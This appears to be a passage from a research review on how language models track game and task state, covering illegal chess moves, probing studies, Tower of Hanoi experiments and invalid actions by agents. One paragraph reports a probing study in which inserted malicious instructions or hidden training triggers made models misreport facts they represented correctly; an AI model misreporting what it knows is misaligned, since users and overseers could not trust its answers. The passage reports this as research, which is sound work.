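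Tang also discusses ChessLLM, a version of OpenLLaMA that other researchers trained on a large set of positions with Stockfish's best moves. The researchers reported that 99.11% of its moves were legal. If this is right, chess training turned a model that rarely finds a legal move in puzzles into one that almost always finds one, at least on the positions they used. Tang could not check the result because the researchers had not released the model, data or training code.

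These specialised models show that a model can play legal moves without being large and general-purpose. They also show that a high rate of legal moves may hold only for a narrow range of positions. The puzzle version of KinGPT never saw the exact positions in the test, but they came from the same database as its training puzzles. Its 98.5% rate is strong evidence that it can handle new positions of that kind, but little evidence of how it would do on random boards or in long games.

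### The newest models

The averages from 2025 no longer describe the best models. In September 2025, Saplin, one of the creators of LLM CHESS, updated *Can LLMs Play Chess?* to say that recent reasoning models such as GPT-5 could beat an average player on Chess.com. In the LLM CHESS paper's tests against a chess engine, the strongest model, o3 at low effort, had an estimated Elo rating of 758, compared with an average of 611 for Chess.com players.

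By late 2026, leading reasoning models almost never made an illegal move in ordinary games on one public leaderboard. The following figures count first attempts only:

| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Games | Legal first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | February 2026 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 6 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | November 2026 | 10 | 99.7% |
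| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% |

The harness gives the model the board in two forms, along with the full move history and any reasoning from earlier turns, but no list of legal moves. After one illegal move, the model receives a warning and another chance, and a second illegal attempt loses the game.

Models with little or no reasoning did much worse in the same harness a year earlier. In seven of its games on 2 December 2025, GPT-5.1 won because its opponent made two illegal attempts. All seven games ended within 14 moves. The opponents were GPT-5 Mini at minimal effort and versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched off. Seven selected games cannot establish a rate, but they show that fairly recent models could fail early with little or no reasoning.

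The late-2026 figures also rest on few games. If a model makes about 40 moves per game, it makes about 520 in 13 games, so a legality rate of 99.8% means one illegal move. Six games without an illegal move would be unsurprising even if the true rate of illegal moves were 1%. The improvement since GPT-3.5 is far too large to be chance, but the differences among these four entries could be. Ordinary games also contain few positions like the random boards on which GPT-5 still failed after long reasoning, so a model that almost never makes illegal moves in these games may still make them often on unusual boards.

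## Finding which step failed

An overall illegal-move rate does not show whether a model lost track of the position, misapplied a rule, went wrong in choosing a move or wrote its move incorrectly. To find out, experimenters can ask the model for an intermediate result, such as the current position, or supply that result and see whether the errors go away.

### Asking where one piece can go

Toshniwal and colleagues found a way to test what a chess network represents about the board without using a probe. Their networks read UCI notation with one token per square, so a game record can be cut off after the start square of a move. The network then has to predict the end square, and its prediction shows which squares it treats as legal for that piece. Some prompts use the start square of the player's actual move. Others use the square of a different type of piece, which makes it harder for the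 network to succeed by imitating likely human moves.

In the earlier example, Black plays the illegal bishop move f8d6 despite having a pawn on d6. Similar prompts about other pieces can help to show whether the network failed to track the pawn's move d7d6 or failed to apply a rule.

| Start square in the prompt | Legal end squares on the true board | Legal end squares if the network missed d7d6 |
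|---|---|---|
| f8 (bishop) | e7 | e7, d6, c5, b4, a3 |
| c8 (bishop) | d7, e6, f5, g4, h3 | none |
| d6 (pawn) | d5 | none, because the square is empty |

Suppose the network answers d6 when given f8, but g4 when given c8 and d5 when given d6. It has registered that the pawn moved from d7 to d6, so it probably made the illegal bishop move because it failed to apply a rule. If its answers for c8 and d6 are nonsensical, it more likely failed to update the board. This evidence is indirect, because c8g4 is a common move and a network might produce it without tracking the pawn.

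Toshniwal and colleagues also gave the network a type of piece and asked for a start square, which tests whether it can locate, say, a knight that can move.

### Three kinds of illegal move

The same researchers sorted the illegal answers to start-square prompts by what was wrong with them:

- *Wrong piece:* the piece on the start square could not reach the end square even on an empty board. The network may have the wrong piece in mind, or may not know how the right one moves.
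- *Blocked path:* the piece moves that way, but another piece is in the way. The network may have lost track of the blocking piece or ignored it.
- *King left in check:* the move would be legal if it did not leave the player's own king under attack. The network may have misplaced the attacker or the king, or failed to apply the rule about check.

Each class is compatible with a failure of either the state or the rules, so the classes narrow down the cause without settling it.

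UCI notation never names the moving piece, so a network has to work out that the piece on c6 is a knight from its starting square, b8. Toshniwal and colleagues added the piece type to some moves in the training games, then tested the networks on records without these labels. With the smallest training set, 15,000 games, wrong-piece errors fell from 168 to 20 per 1,000 prompts. The labels did not consistently reduce the other two classes of error.

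This pattern suggests that most wrong-piece errors came from not knowing which piece was on the square. The labels supply that information, but they don't directly indicate which squares are blocked or which king is under attack. However, they could also have made it easier to learn how each piece moves, because a network given the word "knight" next to a move can group all the knight moves together. The experiment therefore narrows the problem to the piece's identity or its movement, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

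Toshniwal and colleagues also found that their networks needed access to the entire game. Designs that only approximated full attention to earlier moves did significantly worse. If a rook has stood on the same square for sixty moves, a network that can't attend that far back has to carry the rook's position forward in some other way.

### Rebuilding the position from the moves

Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025) tests the first step directly in general-purpose models by giving them the moves of a game and asking for the resulting position. According to *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), the game is in standard notation, the model has to write the position in FEN, and the main score is the share of exact matches.

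Early results on this kind of task were poor. *ChessGPT* (2023), which introduced the chess-trained models Tang later tested, included conversions from UCI and standard notation to FEN. The two baseline models without chess training wrote positions that were less than 10% similar to the true ones. Copying out the starting position would score higher than that on most measures of similarity, so these models may have failed to write a usable FEN at all. The paper also found that reproducing the full board was harder than naming a legal end square for one piece, which requires only part of the board.

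Requiring an exact match is a harsh test of a predicted position, but counting wrong characters can be misleading. If the predicted position lacks a king, more than 98% of its squares can still be right, but no sensible game can continue from it. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores a predicted position by the moves it allows. Precision, pₘ, is the probability that a sequence of m random legal moves from the predicted position is also legal from the true one. Recall, rₘ, is the probability that such a sequence from the true position is also legal from the predicted one.

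If a model writes the example position with Black's queen's pawn still on d7, it gets 62 of 64 squares right, or 97%. But the board it wrote allows 30 moves, of which only 19 are legal in the true position, so the precision for a single move is 19/30, or 63%. The true position allows 27 moves, so the recall is 19/27, or 70%. If the same share of moves stayed legal at every further step, this one misplaced pawn would reduce the precision for four moves to 0.63⁴, or about 16%.

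Harang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 10,000 games from Lichess, cut to lengths between 5 and 50 moves, and asked for each position in FEN. The average four-move precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If every position were equally inaccurate, the share of legal moves per step would have fallen from 88% to 35%. But an average of 0.6 could also come from perfect boards in six games out of ten and useless ones in the rest.

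The scores also became less correlated with edit distance (the number of characters that need changing) as the games got longer. Edit distance is therefore least informative for the longest games, where the model does worst.

The paper reports that the probability of a legal next move remained near one, even for long games, but it is unclear which moves this refers to. If they are moves from GPT-4o's reconstructed boards, the claim fits badly with a four-move precision of 0.015. If they are moves GPT-4o would play itself, the model could continue a game far better than it could describe the position.

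A failed reconstruction is weak evidence that a model has lost track of the position. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may track a position and still write it out incorrectly, for example because of formatting errors. FEN requires the model to count consecutive empty squares, which it never needs to do in order to move. A successful reconstruction is much better evidence that the model can work out the position, but the model may do so only when asked and rely on a method that takes less computation when it plays.

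### Rule questions with the board supplied

To test the second step, an experimenter can give the model the board and ask about the rules. Wen and colleagues' set of 3,500 chess questions includes 1,100 basic ones, 100 for each of 11 tasks. Eight tasks start from a position in FEN. The model may have to list all the pieces, find every legal move for one piece or for the whole side, identify which piece is giving check, or name the squares that a piece attacks or protects. In the other three tasks, the model has to track the position from a given starting point over 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 moves, counting moves by both sides.

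With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 answered 97% of these basic questions correctly, but it could still have a serious weakness in a single task. If all the errors were in one task, such as listing every legal move, its accuracy on that task would be only about two-thirds. If they were all in the three state-tracking tasks, its accuracy across those three would still be close to 90%. However, the sequences are short, and GPT-5 could write out the board after each move.

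The scoring is also stricter than legal play requires. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer key exactly, so a model that judges each of 27 moves correctly 99% of the time would produce a perfect list in about 76% of positions. That model might still rarely play an illegal move, since it needs to be right only about the move it picks. In the state-tracking tasks, an answer with the wrong move counter is marked wrong, even though the counter doesn't affect which moves are legal.

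Some of the answers are also questionable. In the tasks about which squares a piece attacks or controls, the key gives no squares for a piece pinned to its king. But a pinned rook, bishop or queen can often move along the line of the pin and may even capture the piece pinning it. A model that applies the rules of chess correctly could therefore lose marks.

A model given the board also has to read the FEN, which a model given only the moves does not. Wen and colleagues tested this step by adding a plain list of the pieces and their squares. The FEN already implies everything in the list, but adding the list raised the overall score of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 14.5% to 23.5% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 24.1% to 31.0%. Changing the examples in the prompt had almost no effect. Part of the gain may be trivial, because one of the tasks asks for this same list. Those questions make up 2.9% of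 the full set, so copying the answer could account for at most 2.9 percentage points of either increase. Most of the rest probably comes from positions that the models had misread.

Wen and colleagues also read GPT-5's wrong answers to the full set of questions and found four common problems. The model misread the board (for example, by inventing a piece), made mistakes about legality, analysed a position correctly but then gave a different or inferior final move, or concluded that a question had no answer when it did. The first three correspond roughly to the state, the rules and the choice of a move. Wen and colleagues don't report how often each problem occurred, and many of the inferior moves were presumably legal, so we can't use the list to work out how much each problem contributes to an illegal-move rate.

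### Positions that cannot occur

Another test of rule knowledge is whether a model notices that a position breaks the rules. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to evaluate 500 impossible positions and told them to decline if a position was illegal. The positions had faults such as two white kings, no black king, a white pawn on the first rank, or ranks full of pawns. DeepSeek Chat rejected the fewest, 44.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most, 96.0%. Gemini was the only model that reasoned before answering, which may explain its lead. GPT-5.1, with reasoning off, rejected 90%.

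Two of the program's six patterns often failed to produce the intended violation. For example, one pattern was supposed to put both kings in check, but the side that had just moved was in check in only 25 of its 81 positions. All 500 positions were still invalid, but those without the intended violation were usually invalid because a castling right or an en passant square did not fit the pieces. Overlooking such a detail in the FEN is a much smaller mistake than accepting a board with two white kings.

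A high rejection rate is impressive only if the model also accepts legal positions. In another part of the study, Hu and colleagues rotated legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which leaves them legal. Asked 3,000 times in total to evaluate a rotated position, the six models called it illegal or impossible 1,324 times (44%). Of these answers, 818 included the claim that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

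The models evidently know that a side has only one king, since they give this as the reason, so they must have misread the string. A wrong verdict on an impossible position may also be a reading error, which means the 44.2% to 96.0% range measures a mixture of reading and rule knowledge. Spotting an impossible board is a different skill from moving legally on a possible one, since a model could always move its knights correctly without checking how many kings there are.

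### Adding and removing information

In the tests so far, a model answers questions about a position. Kolasani and colleagues instead changed the information a model received while it played. They had Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort, play against a random opponent, with 30 games per setting. In the scores below, a draw counts as half a win.

| What the model receives | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
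|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request (default) | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always shown, legal moves on request | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always shown, board on request | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both always shown | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Both always shown, plus earlier moves | 66.7% | 95.0% |
| Default plus earlier moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Default, but with the board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
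| Board in FEN on request, no legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

In the paper's main text, Kolasani and colleagues compare the last row with the first and conclude that o4-mini did better without the list of legal moves. But the two rows also differ in board format. The default board is a diagram that omits castling rights, so the researchers replaced it with FEN when they removed the list. They explain in an appendix that the last row should be compared with the row above it. In that comparison, o4-mini does about 8 points worse without the list and Grok almost 27 points worse. The drop for o4-mini amounts to two and a half games out of 30 and could easily be chance, while Grok's amounts to eight games and is harder to explain that way.

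These scores are only loosely related to illegal moves. In the default setting, neither model lost a game through unusable answers or illegal moves, so o4-mini's rise from 73.3% to 96.7% must come from turning draws into wins rather than from fewer forfeits. Likewise, adding the earlier moves lowered o4-mini's rate of serious mistakes from 11.2% to 1.6% of moves but raised its score by only about 3 points. Illegal moves could plausibly explain much of a change only where the list is missing, and even there a model may just overlook good moves that the list would have included.

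The harness also returns the current position in FEN whenever a model attempts an illegal move. In every setting, then, a model that misread the diagram gets a second description of the board before it tries again. An experiment designed to isolate the model's representation of the board would have to remove this feedback.

### An invented comparison

A cleaner experiment would record illegal first attempts on the same positions under three conditions. This table uses invented figures to show how one might read the results.

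| Invented model | Illegal with moves only | Illegal with the board | Illegal with the board and the legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| C | 20% | 26% | 2% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 2% |

The obvious interpretation of model A's results is that 12 points come from losing track of the position, 6 from applying the rules wrongly, and 2 from choosing or writing the move. Model B seems to track the position about as well as it can read one it is shown, and to have trouble mainly with the rules or with reading. The four models have the same error rate with a list of legal moves, and three of them have the same rate with moves only, so neither rate alone would show these differences.

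The subtraction doesn't work for model C, because it would attribute −6 points to state tracking. C might have seen many game records and few FEN strings, which would make the board harder for it to read than the moves. Something similar may happen in practice. In tests by Liu and colleagues, three chat models given only the moves played legally slightly more often than GPT-4.1 did when given the board in FEN. This is weak evidence, because the models and prompts were different.

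Model D shows a problem with high error rates. The difference between the first two conditions is 20 points, as if tracking mattered only moderately. But with the board, only 40% of D's moves are legal, and without it half of those are lost. If the steps failed independently, the chance of a legal move would be a product,

P(legal) = P(state step succeeds) × P(rule step succeeds) × P(last two steps succeed)

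and the right comparison would be a ratio. For D, the state step would then succeed only half the time (0.2/0.4), compared with 87% for A (0.80/0.92).

The ratio isn't exact either. In the formula, "succeeds" can only mean that the step does not spoil the move, because a move chosen from a wrong board is often legal. In the example position, random play from the outdated board is legal 63% of the time. If model A's wrong boards were like that one, a 12-point difference would mean that its board was wrong in about a third of positions (0.12/0.37). The new information may also change which move the model prefers, and a simple pawn move is less likely to be illegal than a king move in a crowded position. A model given a list of legal moves can also copy one without using the board.

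An experimenter can learn more by comparing the results for each position. If a model plays f8d6 when given only the moves but plays a legal move when given the board, it plausibly lost track of the position. If it plays f8d6 both times, the experimenter can ask what is on d6 and where the bishop can go. The problem is with the rules if the model answers "a black pawn" but still lists d6 as a legal destination, and with choosing a move if it correctly leaves d6 off the list but plays there anyway.

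Testing the last two steps requires another change. If the harness numbers the legal moves and the model only has to give a number, it can't make errors in chess notation. Any remaining failures come from not following the instructions or from a slip between choosing a move and giving its number.

### When the board is in the text

Written reasoning changes what all these tests measure. A network that answers immediately has to compute the position in its activations, but a reasoning model can write "Black has a knight on c6 and a pawn on d6" and use that text as input for every later token. A probe applied just after the last move of the game might therefore decode an inaccurate board from a model that is about to write down a correct one.

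Wen and colleagues ran six models with and without reasoning on their full set of questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 79.3%. These gains don't show that the underlying network tracks positions better, because it may use the same imperfect method for each move and avoid mistakes by having to take only one short step at a time.

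When a model writes out the board, an experimenter can diagnose an illegal move by looking for the first false statement. If the model correctly records the pawn's move to d6 but later writes that d6 is empty, it made the error in rereading or copying. If it records the pawn correctly throughout but writes that f8d6 is legal, it got the rule wrong.

But the text may not determine the move. A model could choose a move early and write an analysis that fits it, or reach a sound conclusion and then answer with something else, as GPT-5 sometimes did. As with activations, the experimenter can test this by editing the written board, for example by moving the pawn back to d7, and letting the model continue. If f8d6 becomes more likely and moves by the c8 bishop become less likely, the model is using the text. If nothing changes, the model probably wasn't using the written board, or it went back to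 the original moves.

Writing out the board does not guarantee better moves. In Liu and colleagues' test that gave models only the moves, DeepSeek-R1 moved legally far less often than the chat models that seemed to guess. A model that relies on a wrong board can do worse than one that relies on common replies. Legality alone would suggest that R1 was further from having a world model than the others, although it was the only one whose output showed an attempt to track the board.

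### What illegal moves prove

Marcus and Kreinin, two critics of language models, argue that illegal moves show these models lack world models. The rules of chess are common in training text, and models can usually recite them. A program that kept track of the board and checked every move against it would never play an illegal move, so a model that plays one seems not to be doing this.

If a world model has to be sound, one illegal move is enough to show that a network doesn't have one. That inference fails if a world model is just an internal representation from which one can recover the game state, because some networks, such as Karvonen's chess networks, have such a representation and still make illegal moves.

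When a model plays an illegal move, it is often a good guess that it has lost track of the board at that moment, but this is not always true. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues moved pinned pieces even though its input contained the entire board. Most of the illegal moves that Balogh and Jelasity provoked in their networks trained on more data were also illegal on the board decoded from the same network. In LLM CHESS, models sometimes chose a move that was missing from a list of legal moves they had just requested.

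The critics could make a more defensible claim about probability. Illegal moves are more likely from a model without a usable board, so each one is some evidence that the model lacks one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each kind of model plays illegal moves. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a usable board does so 1% of the time and a model that only continues familiar patterns does so 25% of the time. One illegal move then favours the second explanation by 25 to 1. But each legal move favours the first by 0.99 to 0.75, so twelve legal moves are enough to cancel the illegal one, if we treat the moves as independent. A blunder picked from a transcript therefore proves little unless we know how many legal moves surround it. The critics' conclusion is reasonable for a model that breaks the rules as often as a simple guesser.

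Human players also make illegal moves, and tournament rules set penalties for them. We don't conclude that these players have no idea where the pieces are. But the comparison with models is limited, because experienced players who can see the board rarely make illegal moves, while some of the models in the previous section made them in most positions.

The usual reply to the critics is that errors rule out a sound world model but not a partial one. This is logically correct, but almost any error rate is compatible with a language model representing part of the board correctly. The reply alone therefore gives no reason to believe that a partial world model exists.

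The idea that a network has a partly correct board is useful only if it predicts something about the errors. Such a network should do much better than a guesser on some facts and consistently fail on others. Toshniwal and colleagues' small network did this after training with piece labels. Only 2% of prompts led it to send a piece somewhere that type of piece could never go, but blocked paths and exposed kings remained a problem. One would also expect a partial model from the training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the next move, because details that rarely affect that prediction, such as castling rights in a position where nobody would castle, bring little benefit.

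GPT-4o's reconstructed boards support the reply less well. After five moves, their precision was about 0.6, far above the 0.0008 that Harang and colleagues measured for random boards, so the model had recovered much of the position. After fifty moves, precision was down to 0.015. At that level, a short sequence of moves that is legal on the reconstructed board can almost never be played in the real game, so the board is of little use for choosing a move, even if it could still be called a partial model of the position. Defenders of partial world models need to say which facts the model gets right and for how long, and to show that its moves depend on them.

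The best reasoning models now make almost no illegal moves in ordinary games, so the main premise of the critics' argument no longer holds for those games. But in the leaderboard tests behind those figures, the models see the current board and can check a candidate move in writing before they answer. Their legal moves are good evidence that they can apply the rules to a board they are shown, but don't establish that they can also keep track of a position internally. To test that, an experimenter would have to withhold the board, prevent the models from writing one out, and use games that soon leave familiar openings.

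## State tracking in agents that act over many steps

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as editing a file or pressing a button on a website, and other software carries it out. The software adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model chooses again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Like a chess player, the model needs to keep track of what earlier actions have changed. Errors in board games may therefore be a clue to how agents go wrong, although agents also work under conditions not found in chess or Othello.

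### From moves to actions

| Board game | Agent |
|---|---|
| A move | A command, a file edit or a request to a website |
| Legality | The action's preconditions, meaning what has to be true for it to work |
| The pieces on the board | Files, database entries, accounts |
| Castling rights | Facts that the current screen leaves out, such as whether a customer has already had a refund |
| The rook that moves in castling | Side effects, such as the files that disappear when an agent deletes their folder |

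Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, define an invalid action in much the same way as an illegal move. Let s be the state of the workspace just before action a, and let φ(a) be the set of conditions that the action takes for granted. The function ψ(p, s) checks whether condition p holds in s. The violated conditions are

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

and the action is invalid if this set is not empty. Suppose an agent renames a file and ten steps later tries to open it under the old name. This is the same kind of error as the knight move b8a6 in the earlier example, which starts from a square that the knight has left.

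The steps from a game's record to a move also apply to agents. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without any attack, has separate categories for losing track of completed steps, acting before a precondition holds, and calling a tool with missing or malformed details. These correspond roughly to errors in the state, the rules and the notation.

Agent tasks resemble chess less in other respects. A chess game always begins from the same position, while an agent usually starts in a workspace it has never seen. It can inspect the workspace, so it needs less memory than a model that plays chess from the moves alone, but it has to do so at the right times, and models often fail to. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), agents tended to act as if everything started out empty. One agent went to the checkout without accounting for a banana that was already in the shopping basket. In *MANTRA*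 (2026), which tests whether agents follow written procedures, 76% of failed checks came from skipping a required call, typically a lookup that should have come before a change.

Failed actions often return an error message, which helps, but some fail silently. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a finding that agents recover 37% less well from failures without an explicit error. The rules are also incomplete, because nobody can list every precondition of a change to a large program or a customer's account. Other people may also change the state in the meantime, so even a model that tracks its own actions perfectly can have an outdated picture of it.

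Perhaps the most important difference from games is the effect of a valid action based on a wrong state. In chess, a legal move chosen from an outdated board can at worst lose the game. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a web agent that acts as if it has opened one user's profile while the page still shows another's. Its edits go through without an error, so a count of invalid actions would miss that it changed the wrong person's profile.

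### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Much of the argument about long action sequences concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n discs of different sizes. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving only the top disc from a peg each time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They asked for the complete list of moves and checked each one with a simulator. Claude solved nearly all puzzles with five discs. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and accuracy fell to almost zero with more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

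Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment measured limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000, but a solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550. Lawsen accepts that the failures began well before the limit and suggests that the models were shortening long answers even when they had room to continue, as some of their outputs indicated. This doesn't fit the errors very well, because shortening an answer would explain why it stopped early but not why it contained a wrong move. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

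In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output length explains models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves, then repeated this from the new position. Success still fell sharply at around eight discs, though they ran only ten trials per size. In another version, two copies of the model took turns and had to infer the position from each other's latest moves. The copies began to struggle at four discs. In most of these trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing, so counting illegal moves alone would have missed the failure.

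Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The computer keeps track of the discs when such a program runs, so the result shows that the models knew the procedure, which few people doubted, but not whether they could carry it out themselves. An agent that can run code may only need to know the procedure.

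Lawsen's other objection, that the original study had counted models as failing on puzzles with no solution, was right. In the study's second puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases but point out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, yet often failed with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty, since a long solution that repeats a simple pattern may need hardly any state tracking.

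The same doubt applies to the Tower of Hanoi. In the shortest solution, the number of the move determines which disc moves, and each disc always travels round the pegs in the same direction, so someone could write the whole list of moves by counting. A correct list is therefore weaker evidence of state tracking than a long legal game of chess.

### When earlier errors cause later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A model that was right 99% of the time at every turn would take about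 69 turns to reach a 50% chance of having made a mistake.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues judged each turn by whether the model correctly updated its own last total, so carrying forward a wrong total does not explain the decline. They suspected that models imitate their own mistakes. To test this, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too were less accurate when it did.

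A network trained to predict what comes next may tend to follow a bad sequence with another bad step. This may also be why Karvonen's chess networks played much worse after random opening moves.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues note that the models' written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Training that rewards success, rather than likely continuations, may also have helped. Telling models to check their previous total gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Showing the model only the last few turns worked better, but only because the last total contains everything needed to calculate the next one. It would not work for a chess game recorded as moves alone.

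In another test, models received all the words at once. GPT-5 could add the numbers for 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do so for 432. Large models without written reasoning failed beyond six words. Addition allows a shortcut because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so the researchers repeated the test with small matrices to multiply, whose order does matter. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices.

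Keeping a running total is very different from office work, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this effect, in which a model copies its own errors. They acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. An agent that repeats a useless search may instead have a bad plan.

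### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning phase, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The system made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly.

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model answered with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were wrong more often.

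If an answer is right with probability p, the competing answers are all the same wrong one, and errors are independent, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, a run of a million moves without voting would almost never be perfect. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. It matters a great deal whether errors are independent, as it did for retries in chess. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. But one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, so some positions were much harder than others.

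The supplied strategy and the restriction to one move at a time are the more likely reasons this system got past eight discs when Gemini did not, although the models also differed. Voting was probably not the reason, because at 99.9% accuracy per move, the system would complete the 255 moves for eight discs about 77% of the time without it.

Each model call had to track only one move, because the prompt always included the current position. The run is therefore evidence for keeping the state outside the model, but it doesn't show that a model can follow a million changes. Ordinary agent tasks also lack some of the conditions that made the run succeed. Each Hanoi position has one correct next move under the given strategy, so the votes can match exactly, whereas two good edits to a program may have no lines in common. If someone else has changed a file since the agent last read it, every voter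 will start from the same wrong state and may well agree on the same wrong action.

### Hidden state in ordinary text

Agents also have to keep track of facts that people describe in words. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) described the contents of several boxes, listed operations such as moving a book from one box to another, and asked what a box contained at the end. Of the models they tested, only the GPT-3.5 family, which had trained on a large amount of code, could do this without further training. Those models are now far out of date, but the design is still useful because it separates boxes that the operations changed from boxes they left alone. For an unchanged box, a model can copy the opening description, much as a probe can score well on chess pieces that never leave their starting squares.

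In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (ICLR 2025), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used probes to extract facts from the models' activations. Given a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the probes identify the names and jobs, then match each name to its job. The matching uses a set of directions in which the vectors for "Greg" and "nurse" are similar but those for "Greg" and "physicist" are not. They trained the probes on simple template sentences, and the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

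They then tested cases in which the model's answer contradicted the text because of an inserted malicious instruction, a hidden trigger from training, or gender bias. The facts decoded from the activations were still correct. This resembles the chess networks that made an illegal move while their last layer encoded a board on which that move was illegal. The result shows that a model can represent a state correctly and still misreport it. It doesn't show that a model can update a state over many actions, because the facts in these texts don't change and the probes can recognise only a fixed set of properties.

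Agents may fail in a similar way even when they are told the current state. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), models had to predict the effect of a tool call from a full description of the current state. In one case, a task was "in progress" and the call marked it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that nothing would change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented an unfinished dependency. Propositional probes might reveal whether such a model represents the correct status in its activations but overrides it, or never represents it correctly.

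### Invalid and outdated actions in practice

Shan and colleagues counted invalid actions in 4,398 public runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software. People checked each suspected case against the state of the workspace at that moment. They confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 actions, or about 8%, were invalid. Missing files and paths accounted for 43% of these, and missing Python modules or names for another 42%. Most of the rest were malformed.

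At least one invalid call occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Failed runs had more chances to include one because they were almost twice as long, averaging 30 actions against 16. Per action, the rates were closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%. Invalid calls also cluster, as illegal moves do. If they were independent, about nine in ten runs of average length would contain one, but only 44% did.

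Not all of these are failures of state tracking. One agent imported `env` from a module that offers only `Env`. It may never have looked at the module, in which case it simply guessed wrong. To distinguish a wrong guess from a tracking failure, one would have to check whether the correct name had already appeared in the text the agent had read. Recovery took a median of three steps. In 30% of the cases the researchers could follow, the agent never made a corrected attempt, and those runs eventually failed.

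*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when the world changes unexpectedly during a task, a problem that a board game cannot pose. For example, prices might shift while an agent is booking the cheapest flight. The researchers kept a task only if the change defeated the original plan, so an agent that never noticed the change would fail. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 35.4% of the 227 tasks. Three common errors were acting on an outdated state, misjudging what had changed, and not checking the new plan's result. The score covers failures of all kinds, and stronger models have appeared since the test in May 2026.

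Even when agents check the state, they do not always act on it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that agents sometimes retrieve the relevant information and then take an action it does not support.

None of these studies tests whether models that make fewer illegal moves in games also take fewer invalid or outdated actions as agents. Because newer and larger models tend to do better at both, a correlation across models would be easy to find but hard to interpret. It would be more informative to train a model to track chess positions and check whether it then takes fewer outdated actions. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose measuring how consistently an agent maintains its picture of a task, partly by inserting facts that contradict later ones. They expect these measurements to predict failures in use, but leave the experiments to future work.

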